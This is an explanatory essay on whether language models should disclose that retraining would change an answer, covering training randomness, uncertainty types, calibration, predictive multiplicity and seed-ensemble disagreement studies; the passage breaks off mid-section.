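# Should a model disclose that retraining would change its answer?

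## Language models, training runs and stated confidence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Their answers are sometimes wrong, so an assistant can add a caveat. Suppose a user asks whether the architect of a small town's railway station also designed its library, and the assistant answers yes. It might add "I am 70% sure" or "another training run of me might well say otherwise."

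The two caveats sound alike but mean different things. "I am 70% sure" is about the answer and the library. To check it, somebody has to find out who designed the building, then check many other answers given with the same confidence. The caveat about another training run is about the model. It is a retraining disclosure, a statement that the answer would probably, or might well, differ if the developer trained the model again. The developer can check this without knowing who designed the library, by training the model afresh several times, asking each new version the question and counting how many answer no.

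An answer can be correct without being stable across training runs, and the reverse is also true. If the training text contains one widely copied mistake about the library, every version of the model may learn it and give the same wrong answer. Or half the versions may answer yes and half no, and the user may happen to have one that is right. A stated confidence of 70% is compatible with all versions answering yes and with three in ten answering no, so a user who sees only the number cannot tell which is the case.

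### How developers train a model

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what it predicts. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, and repeats the process with the next batch.

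Commercial developers publish few details of how they train language models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly all of them, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of models from start to finish. The institute first pretrained the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and other text. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

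Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The Olmo team first fine-tuned the model on examples of good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

Developers make choices at every stage of training. The Olmo team drew up five candidate data mixes for the 100-billion-token stage. For fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel, which set how much each training step changes the weights. They ran each post-training stage several times to see which settings worked because, they explain, theory gives little guidance there. After releasing their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.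 These decisions had nothing to do with railway stations or libraries, but each changed the weights that produce the answer.

### Where chance comes in

Some of what shapes a language model is random. The training program sets the initial weights at random and shuffles the training text. Each training step adjusts the weights produced by earlier steps, so different initial weights or a different text order lead to a different finished model. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) call training "an inherently stochastic process" in *PolyPythias*.

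A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always yields the same sequence. In a training run, the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers can also set a separate seed for each, as *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) does. With the software that van der Wal and colleagues used, a new seed also changes the passages that the model trains on, because the program shuffles whole documents before packing them into passages of fixed length.

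PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used training library, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases or hardware. One reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. Rounding differences in training are usually far smaller, but every later step builds on them.

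Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the model learns from answers it generated partly at random. Feng (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found that small rounding and sampling differences during this stage could change whether a model admits that an attempt failed, even when the objective and all earlier training were the same.

Developers manage this variation in different ways. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a post-training recipe, describes fine-tuning with several seeds and keeping the best single run. Other developers average the weights of several runs. *Command A* (2025), on Cohere's model for businesses, describes "seed merging" of equivalent runs as a way to reduce the effects of starting weights and data order. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports averaging runs trained on the same data in different orders. Merging probably narrows the range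 of possible outcomes but does not eliminate the variation, because merging other runs would have given different weights.

The model that answers the question about the library is therefore one draw from many models that the same developer could have released with the same aims and budget. It matters a good deal whether we count only models trained with new seeds or also those trained on other data mixes, and nothing in the engineering settles which to count.

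### Why a fixed model can still vary

A language model's weights are fixed once training ends, but the model can still give different answers to the same question without retraining. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a process called sampling, the surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

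That should make the output repeatable, but in commercial services it often does not. Thinking Machines traces the problem mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. The difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

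Users can observe sampling variation by repeating a question, but they can't observe retraining instability, which is how likely a plausible retrained version of the model is to give a conflicting answer. Suppose one version assigns 99% probability to yes and another, trained from a different seed, assigns 99% to no. Each will repeat its own answer almost every time, so a user of either version would see only consistent answers. If instead every version assigns 60% to yes and 40% to no, repeated questions will produce a mixture of answers, even though retraining would not change the probabilities.

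### Lack of knowledge and plain chance

Uncertainty about whether the library has one architect or several is epistemic, because a better-informed model would know. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, describe epistemic uncertainty as a gap in knowledge that more data or a more capable model could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no amount of training data would let a model predict the result correctly more than 50% of the time.

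The distinction helps to explain why little can be inferred about retraining from 70% confidence. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, every well-trained version of a model should predict heads with 70% confidence, so retraining would not change the answer. In the library example, 70% may reflect patchy knowledge that each training run fills in differently, or a gap that all versions fill with the same guess.

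Researchers disagree on how to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it lands, which would make the uncertainty epistemic rather than aleatoric. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in how machine learning researchers use the two terms.

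Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner for which only two models still fit the data, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who measure it by how much the plausible models disagree, but close to zero for those who measure it by how many plausible models remain. Under the first measure, instability under retraining is almost epistemic uncertainty by definition. The broader sense of the term, lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce, suits the question of disclosure better because it includes ignorance that every version shares.

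### Calibration and discrimination

A model's stated confidence can be judged on two separate measures, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it marks 70% should be correct. Discrimination is how well the stated numbers separate right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives zero calibration error but assigns right and wrong answers identical scores.

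Another model might also be right 60 times, but state 90% confidence in 50 of its answers and 30% in the other 50. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second are correct, this model is also perfectly calibrated, and a user learns far more from it.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

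AUROC = P(score of right > score of wrong) + ½ · P(scores equal)

The model that always states 60% produces only ties and scores 0.5, which is chance level. For the other model there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. Perfect separation would give 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would stay at 0.81 if the model halved all its numbers. Calibration would get much worse, because answers marked 45% would be right 90% of the time.

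The same two tests apply to a retraining disclosure, with "a retrained version would disagree" in place of "the answer is wrong". If an assistant attached the average rate of disagreement to every answer, its warnings would be calibrated, but readers couldn't use them to tell which answers retraining was more likely to change.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest source is verbalised confidence, which the model states in its output as a number or in words, such as "I am 70% sure". Wang and colleagues note that it takes only a single response and no access to the model's internals. But this statement is also generated text, and training shaped it just as it shaped the answer.

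Researchers can also read the token probabilities from which the software samples. These show how strongly the model favours its answer, but in free text they reflect both uncertainty about facts and the many ways a text could be worded. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Swedish lake Vänern. If the model spreads its probability over several tokens after "Vänern is the largest lake in", that points to missing knowledge. But so many continuations are natural after "Vänern is" that even a model that knew everything about the lake would spread its probability over them.

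An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that all receive the same question. The members may differ only in their seeds, or in data and method as well, and the extent of their disagreement is a measure of uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues stress that the method cannot detect errors that all members share. If every member had absorbed the copied mistake about the library, the ensemble would look sure and be wrong. This is a serious defect when judging whether an answer is correct, but not when judging whether retraining would change it, because the aim then is to find out whether the versions agree.

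Verbalised confidence and token probabilities both come from a single training run. An ensemble includes models from other runs, but it is expensive to train. Ettinger and colleagues report that producing an evaluated 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from scratch took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. A developer could repeat only that stage for much less, but the resulting models would share everything fixed during pretraining. The user has only one model, so a retraining disclosure has to be based on either that model's self-reports or tests the developer ran beforehand.

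## What it means that retraining would change an answer

To test whether retraining would change an answer, a developer first has to decide which parts of training to repeat or change. Suppose that only one web page in the training text names the architect of the town library. If the developer changes only the random seed, every new version still trains on that page, and most may learn the name. If the developer repeats only post-training, all the versions start from the same base model and inherit whatever it learned about the town. If the developer switches to a data mix that leaves the page out, the versions have to guess, and their guesses may differ. Retraining could therefore change the answer when the data changes but not when only the seed does.

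If a model's next release would answer differently, the change may be a correction, because the developer will train that release on later text and try to improve it. Some answers should change because the facts have, such as the name of a town's mayor. Users would probably want to know that a newer model would answer differently, but knowing this tells them about expected progress and little about how arbitrary the current answer is.

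The claim is therefore incomplete until somebody names the set of plausible retrainings, meaning the alternative training runs over which they measure instability.

### How much the choice of set matters

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared two such sets for small classifiers, three of images and one of news articles. They made up to 25 reweighted copies of the training data, which imitate drawing a fresh sample, and trained up to 25 models with different seeds on each copy. They then split the models' disagreement into a part due to seeds and a part due to data. The data part was about 11% as large as the seed part for a set of everyday photographs, 30% for a much larger image collection, 37% for the news articles and 66% for photographs of skin lesions, which had only 900 training images.

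Seeds mattered more than reweighting in every task, but a developer who varied only the seed in the skin task would have missed roughly two fifths of the disagreement. Reweighting is also a mild change, because every example stays in the training data. A new data mix for a language model can drop whole websites, so its effect could be larger.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that ensembles whose models differ only in their seeds completely miss the variation that comes from the data. In their simulations, even resampling a single dataset understated how much predictions varied between models trained on freshly drawn datasets. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

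Ravanbakhsh and colleagues group ensembles of language models by how closely their members are related. Members may differ only in their seeds, come from reruns with small changes to the training recipe, or differ more widely in data, training procedure or architecture. They also found that disagreement shrinks predictably as members share more training before branching off. Repeating only post-training should therefore produce less disagreement than retraining from scratch, although the models in their experiments branched during pretraining.

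Which set suits a disclosure depends on which choices count as accidents. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Developers make intentional choices to get a known effect, and conventional ones out of habit or convenience, without knowing the effect. They usually discover the effect of an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, only after training. Most real choices are a mixture of these types.

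This rule works in the easy cases. If a developer deliberately trains a model to decline medical questions, its refusals are not unstable merely because a model without that training would answer. Random seeds clearly belong in the set. Conventional choices are harder to place. A developer who uses the usual web dataset would probably use it again, so repeated runs would never reveal its influence, even though nobody chose it for its effect on the answer.

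### Counting the versions that disagree

Once the set of retrained versions is fixed, the simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of those versions whose answer conflicts with the deployed model's. When 7 of 10 versions answer A and 3 answer B, the flip rate is 0.3 if the deployed model answers A and 0.7 if it answers B.

Pairwise disagreement does not depend on which version the developer released. It is the chance that two versions drawn at random give conflicting answers:

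pairwise disagreement = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of versions that give answer k. In the example, pairwise disagreement is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. This is also the average flip rate if the deployed model is also chosen at random, since 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Pairwise disagreement is useful to a developer who wants to know how unstable the answer to a question is, but a user who has already received answer A needs the flip rate for A.

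Both measures need a rule for what counts as a conflict. "1961" and "4 August 1961" are compatible answers to a question about a birth date. But "in the 1890s" is compatible with both 1893 and 1897, which conflict with each other, so answers do not always fall into the separate groups the formula requires. Somebody also has to decide whether "I don't know" conflicts with a date.

Both numbers are imprecise when they come from a small sample. If three of ten versions flip, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), which examines how seeds affect individual predictions as well as overall scores, uses five seeds and one model, RoBERTa-large. Even if five versions all agree, the true flip rate could be as high as 45% at the same confidence level, and it would take forty agreeing versions to lower that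 limit to about 7%.

### Equally good models that disagree

Researchers met this problem earlier in simpler systems that predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, gave the name predictive multiplicity to the existence of about equally accurate models that make conflicting predictions for the same case. Their set contains every model of a given type whose number of errors is within a chosen margin of the baseline model's. They define two measures over it:

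- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single good model conflicts with the baseline.
- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one good model conflicts with the baseline.

"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" gives an example with 400 cases that have two yes-or-no features, 100 cases for each combination. The correct label is positive when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier separates positives from negatives with one straight line, so it must get at least one of the four combinations wrong, and its error rate is at least 25%. Four classifiers achieve that rate, each failing on a different combination. If one of them is the baseline, each of the others conflicts with it on 200 cases, so the discrepancy (the largest share of cases on which any one equally accurate classifier conflicts with the baseline) is 50%. The ambiguity (the share of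 cases on which at least one such classifier conflicts with the baseline) is 100%.

In the same example, the flip rate distinguishes cases that ambiguity counts alike. All three other classifiers disagree with the baseline on the combination it gets wrong, so the flip rate there is 1. On each of the remaining combinations, only one of the three disagrees, for a flip rate of 1/3.

Using real data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one could conflict with it on over 17% of predictions. For 44% of predictions, the result depended on which good model the developer chose. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the models that disagreed most with the best one. Ordinary retraining does no such search, so although a conflicting model exists for 44% of predictions, the chance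 that retraining would produce one could be far lower.

An exhaustive search is infeasible for a language model. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) studies predictive multiplicity in language models that make predictions from tables of data, and instead samples 40 models per dataset, fine-tuned with different seeds. This is closer to what a retraining disclosure would describe, although a sample can miss rare models that give a different answer.

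Two models can also give the same yes-or-no answer but different probabilities. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, define the viable prediction range as the lowest and highest risk estimates that any good model gives for one individual. In their illustration, two models of nearly equal quality make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case, but one puts one individual's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. The flip rate is zero, yet a doctor or a lender might act differently on the two numbers. Their method lets the user set how similar in performance two models must be to count as competing, and how far apart two estimates must be to count as conflicting. An assistant that states probabilities would need the same two settings.

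### Separating disagreement from doubt that every version shares

Counting answers can overstate the effect of retraining when each version's answers vary from sample to sample. Suppose every version assigns 60% to yes and 40% to no. If the developer samples one answer from each, the pairwise disagreement will be about 0.48, even though retraining did not change the probabilities. The developer could instead ask each version many times and keep its most frequent answer, or compare the versions' probabilities directly.

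The usual way to compare probabilities relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A version that puts all its probability on one answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two answers gives 1 bit. Averaging the versions' probabilities produces a pooled prediction, whose entropy divides exactly into two parts:

entropy of the pooled prediction = mean entropy of the members + ensemble disagreement

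*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, credits the formalization to 2018 work by Depeweg and colleagues. Suppose every version of the model gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. The pooled prediction is also 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so disagreement, the difference between the two entropies, is 0.

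Now suppose half the versions give A 99% and the other half give B 99%. The pooled prediction is again an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's entropy is only about 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the versions. A user who saw only the pooled 50% could not tell this case from the coin.

The table adds two cases in which disagreement and the flip rate come apart.

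| Probability that the versions give to A | Pooled entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) | Does the likeliest answer vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Every version has a tie |
| Half 99%, half 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | Yes, half say A and half say B |
| Half 51%, half 49% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | Yes, half say A and half say B |
| Half 95%, half 60% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 | No, all say A |

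When retrained versions of a model each give an answer a probability of about 50%, a tiny change in the weights can flip which answer is most likely. A warning about retraining would then be true but nearly useless, because the same model would often change its answer if the user asked again. If half the versions give an answer 95% and the other half 60%, they all prefer the same answer but differ noticeably in confidence. A developer should probably record both how often the preferred answer changes and how much confidence varies.

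Many researchers call the mean member entropy aleatoric and the disagreement epistemic, but those labels are risky here. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that mean member entropy also includes any ignorance that all members share. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement can fall to zero while ignorance remains. In Young's example, all the training data comes from a region where labels are coin flips, and the question concerns another region, where one hidden fact fixes the label. More data of the same kind never helps, but a single observation from the other region would reveal that fact. A training method that reliably finds the best prediction from this data gives 50% every time, so the versions agree perfectly even though the hidden fact remains unknown.

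Young shows in a simplified case that when models fit their training data exactly, their disagreement reflects their random starting weights, and a training setting controls its size. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that the disagreement term measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Both findings are serious objections to using disagreement to measure ignorance, but weaker objections to using it to measure retraining instability, which is about conflict between versions. They also mean that a developer could lower the measured disagreement by changing the training procedure, without teaching the model anything.

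### Four things that look like instability

Retrained versions can agree on a wrong answer, as with the widely copied mistake about the library. Jiménez and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds to fit a curve that was too intricate in one region for any of them to learn. The models agreed closely there and were all wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. The errors of two graders that differed only in their reinforcement learning seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This is only one pair, but it illustrates why agreement between retrained versions is weak evidence that an answer is true.

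Mean member entropy measures resampling variance, the variation between one model's repeated answers. This variance can be large even when disagreement between members is zero, as in the coin example.

Sensitivity to wording also concerns one fixed model. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where differently worded or arranged prompts lead to similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They adapt the ambiguity measure of Marx and colleagues to count the questions on which at least two prompts lead to different answers. On Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they changed only the order of the options. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy stayed around 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but its answer changed on about 60% of questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct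 had almost the same accuracy, and its answer changed on 31%.

They also measure self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer. This is one minus the pairwise disagreement, calculated across prompts instead of retrained versions. They treat a question as prompt-sensitive if its self-consistency is below 0.8. With only two possible answers, a question reaches 0.8 if at least about 89% of the prompts lead to the same one.

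One example concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version both chose a wrong drug at first. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base model switched between answers, but the tuned model always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Neither pattern shows what retraining would do. One version might choose tetracycline under every ordering while a retrained version always chose amoxicillin, and both would appear perfectly consistent in wording tests.

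Retraining can also change an answer because the question is ambiguous, which is different from the ambiguity that Marx and colleagues measure. "When did the library open?" may refer to the building or to the institution that moved into it. Retrained versions that interpret the question differently will give different dates, though all of them may have learned both. The developer can check for this by asking explicitly about the building and counting the different answers again. If the versions now agree, asking the user which one they mean would help them more than saying that retraining would change the answer.

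### Trying the definition on four questions

If the training text barely mentions the date on which an obscure play opened, different versions of a model may give 1893, 1897 or 1901. The flip rate will be high across new seeds and probably higher across new data. A retraining disclosure is most clearly useful in cases like this. Low stated confidence would give much of the same warning, provided that each version also assigns a low probability to its own guess.

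Retraining would almost never change an answer based on a shared misconception, such as a false story about an inventor that thousands of web pages repeat, so an honest retraining disclosure would not warn the user that the answer is wrong. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi found a similar pattern when they varied the prompt. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular myths, persisted. A user who took "retraining would not change this" as a sign of truth would be worse off than with no disclosure.

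For a coin toss, the flip rate depends on the form of the answer. If the retrained versions may reply "50%", they all agree. If they have to choose one word, some may slightly prefer heads and others tails, and the flip rate could reach one half. Even then, the disagreement term in the entropy decomposition stays near zero, because every version gives heads a probability close to 50%.

The flip rate is well defined even for a question like "Is it wrong to eat meat?", which has no agreed answer against which to check a stated confidence. If half the versions answer yes and half answer no, the user learns something about where the verdict came from, whatever the truth about ethics. But if the developer trains every version to reply that thoughtful people disagree, the flip rate over seeds will be near zero because the developer chose that reply. A developer with another policy might get firm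 verdicts, and whether that difference counts as instability again depends on which versions are included in the set.

### Faithful uncertainty

The closest existing proposal to retraining disclosure concerns a model's consistency with itself. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that models aim for faithful uncertainty, which means that the uncertainty a model expresses should match how likely that same model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again.

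Their reason is that it is hard to know which answers are wrong. In published studies of factual questions, the AUROC of confidence signals is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce errors to 5%. Expressing doubt lets the model give those answers and mark them as tentative.

To measure how firmly a model M holds an answer A, they sample k further answers to the same question and count contradictions:

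confidence of M in A = 1 − (number of sampled answers that contradict A) / k

A second quantity, decisiveness, is the probability a reader would assign to A from the response's wording alone. In practice, another language model estimates it. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across the response's claims. If a model contradicts its answer in 4 of 10 samples, its confidence is 0.6. Saying "I'm about 60% sure" would score 1, and stating the answer flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, would score 0.6.

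Yona and colleagues prefer a version of the measure that gives equal weight to each level of confidence, because otherwise a model that is nearly always sure can score well by never hedging. On this version, wording that ignores the model's actual confidence scores 0.5. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which leaves much room for improvement, and several groups are trying to raise the score through training.

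A model can fully meet this standard even if its retrained versions disagree. Suppose half the versions assign 99% probability to answer A and the other half assign 99% to answer B. Each can faithfully say "I am confident", yet there is an even chance that a retrained version would contradict it. Conversely, if every version assigns 60% to A, each should express doubt, even though retraining would not change that probability.

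Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is feasible because it depends only on the model's internal state. That argument doesn't apply to disclosing that retraining would change an answer, because a retrained version's answer depends on different weights. The current model's weights may contain clues to that answer, but there is no guarantee that they do.

The faithful uncertainty proposal covers only factual questions with clear answers, not ambiguous or contested ones. It uses the term "honest mistakes" for errors that a model makes with genuine confidence, which only better knowledge can fix. Some of those mistakes are common to every version of the model, like the story about the inventor. Others belong to a single training run, like the one that settled firmly on 1893 when other runs settled on 1897. Faithful uncertainty does not warn the user about either kind, but an accurate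 retraining disclosure would flag 1893 as a date that another run might well have contradicted.

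## How often retraining changes factual answers

Researchers do not seem to have published a study in which they trained a current AI assistant several times and counted how often the versions gave users conflicting answers. The available evidence comes from smaller models, from models that share most of their training, and from successive releases that differ by much more than random variation in training. Most of it also measures something other than conflicting answers.

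### Training again from scratch

Van der Wal and colleagues built the PolyPythias, a set of small language models, to find out how much the random seed matters. They took five models from the openly published Pythia family, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each size nine more times, for 45 new runs. The runs all used the same code, settings and 300-billion-token collection of English documents, and differed only in their starting weights and the make-up of their training batches.

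Changing the seed hardly affected average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but it changed many individual answers. The team used Cohen's kappa to compare each model's answers with those of the seed-0 model of the same size. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On two sets of school science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. If the models picked each of four options equally often, a quarter of their answers would match by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that 62.5% matched. Two versions of about equal accuracy would then give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

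Retrained versions of larger models would probably disagree less often, because the models tested know so little that every size did no better than guessing on the harder tests. Agreement between versions was highest, at a kappa of about 0.7, after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models had barely begun to give non-random answers. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the versions started out with the same wrong default answer.

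In two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, seeds 3 and 4, training error spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. Both runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. A developer would probably notice such a failure and discard the run, so these two arguably do not belong in the set of plausible retrainings.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias models at each size, trained with different random seeds, on 4,662 tokens of text. Early in training, the models' predictions became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. The predictions then diverged sharply when the models began to use context, even though each model was getting better at prediction. After about 2,000 steps, the larger models' predictions slowly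 converged again, but those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

The versions converged on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended up further apart than before training, when every version spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. The name of an architect in a small town is a rare content word, so figures averaged over ordinary text probably understate how much retraining affects it. The five runs at 410 million parameters included seed 3, one of the two failed runs, which may exaggerate the disagreement at that size.

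### How disagreement changes with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger models. Their November 2026 paper covers 72 ensembles of public models and small models the team trained to predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. The paper's largest models that differ only by seed are from the Delphi family, with three seeds at each of eleven sizes from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters.

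Their measure of disagreement, which they call spread, builds on the training loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes cost the most. The researchers pool the versions by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result so that it sums to one. The spread is the amount by which pooling lowers the loss:

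spread = average loss of the versions − loss of the pooled prediction

Suppose the next word must be A or B, and one version gives A a probability of 90% while another gives it 10%. The pooled prediction is 50%, with a loss of 0.69 whichever word comes. The two versions' separate losses average 1.20, and the spread is the difference, 0.51. If both versions gave A 90%, pooling would change nothing and the spread would be zero, even if the next word were B.

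Spread falls as models grow, roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

spread ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

Disagreement between a model's versions declines slowly as model size increases. A model ten times larger has 17% to 37% less disagreement. Halving the disagreement takes a model 32 times larger at the steepest rate and nearly 6,000 times larger at the shallowest. The estimated exponent also depends on which runs are included. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded Pythia runs with unusually high loss, and the estimate for that family rose from 0.138 to 0.169 when they included those runs as a check.

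Disagreement fell slowly with model size in large part because of difficult tokens. When the researchers sorted tokens by how hard they were to predict, disagreement fell faster on the easy ones, so the hard ones accounted for a growing share of the remaining disagreement. Disagreement was also higher on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable mathematics, in some cases several times higher than on web pages. After an early stage, further training made little difference, at least in the team's own models.

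In the byte-level models, changing the seed for both the data order and the starting weights raised disagreement by only about 4% compared with changing it for the starting weights alone. Pairs of models from two successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen family, which differ in training data and method, disagreed only slightly more than models that differed by seed. At one billion parameters, the fitted spread is about 0.029 per byte for the Qwen pairs and 0.021 to 0.027 for the seed families. New training data and methods may change predictions less than one would expect, but the families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

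### Visible and invisible uncertainty

No model can predict text perfectly, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues subtract an estimate of this unavoidable loss from the versions' average loss. What remains is error that a better model could in principle remove, and it splits exactly into two parts:

average loss − unavoidable loss = spread + (pooled loss − unavoidable loss)

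Comparing the versions reveals only one part of the uncertainty, the spread. The other part is the error that remains after pooling, which includes errors that all the versions share, for instance because they are all too small to learn something.

The largest Delphi model had an average loss of 0.446 per byte. The researchers put the unavoidable loss at up to 0.334, the lowest loss any model they tested reached on the same text. That leaves an avoidable loss of about 0.113, and disagreement between seeds accounts for 0.016 of it, or 14%. Across all the seed families, disagreement accounted for between 5% and 15% of the avoidable loss. These shares may be too high, because the researchers estimate that the unavoidable loss could be as low as 0.260, which would put Delphi's share below 9%.

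When error is measured by loss, retrained versions of these models share most of it, so their agreement on an answer does not prove that the answer is true.

As models grow, the avoidable error that disagreement misses shrinks faster than the avoidable error it reveals, with exponents of about 0.17 to 0.33. If both trends continued, disagreement would reveal between 13% and 33% of the avoidable error in a trillion-parameter model, depending on the model family. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and even the rise in the revealed share depends on the estimate of unavoidable loss. If that share does rise, disagreement in larger models will be smaller but a better guide to their avoidable error.

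Disagreement between versions already gives some warning of error. The researchers estimated how wrong the versions were in particular contexts by comparing their predictions with those of a stronger model, which stood in for the truth. In the largest models of four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this estimated error, while the entropy of a single version's prediction explained 10% to 27%.

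All of these results measure differences in next-token predictions, which don't show how often users would get conflicting answers. If one version writes that a play "opened" in 1893 and another that it "premiered" in 1893, their token probabilities differ but their answers agree. As with the entropy-based measure, a large difference in probability can leave the preferred answer unchanged, and a tiny one sometimes changes it. A 30% fall in spread could therefore accompany a larger or smaller fall in the flip rate.

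### Sharing part of the training

Training from scratch is expensive, so a developer may prefer to let several versions share the early part of a run and then continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their byte-level models. They saved a partly trained model, continued from it with the remaining text in a different order, and compared the resulting disagreement with that between fully independent runs. The loss of disagreement follows a simple law:

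share of disagreement lost = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

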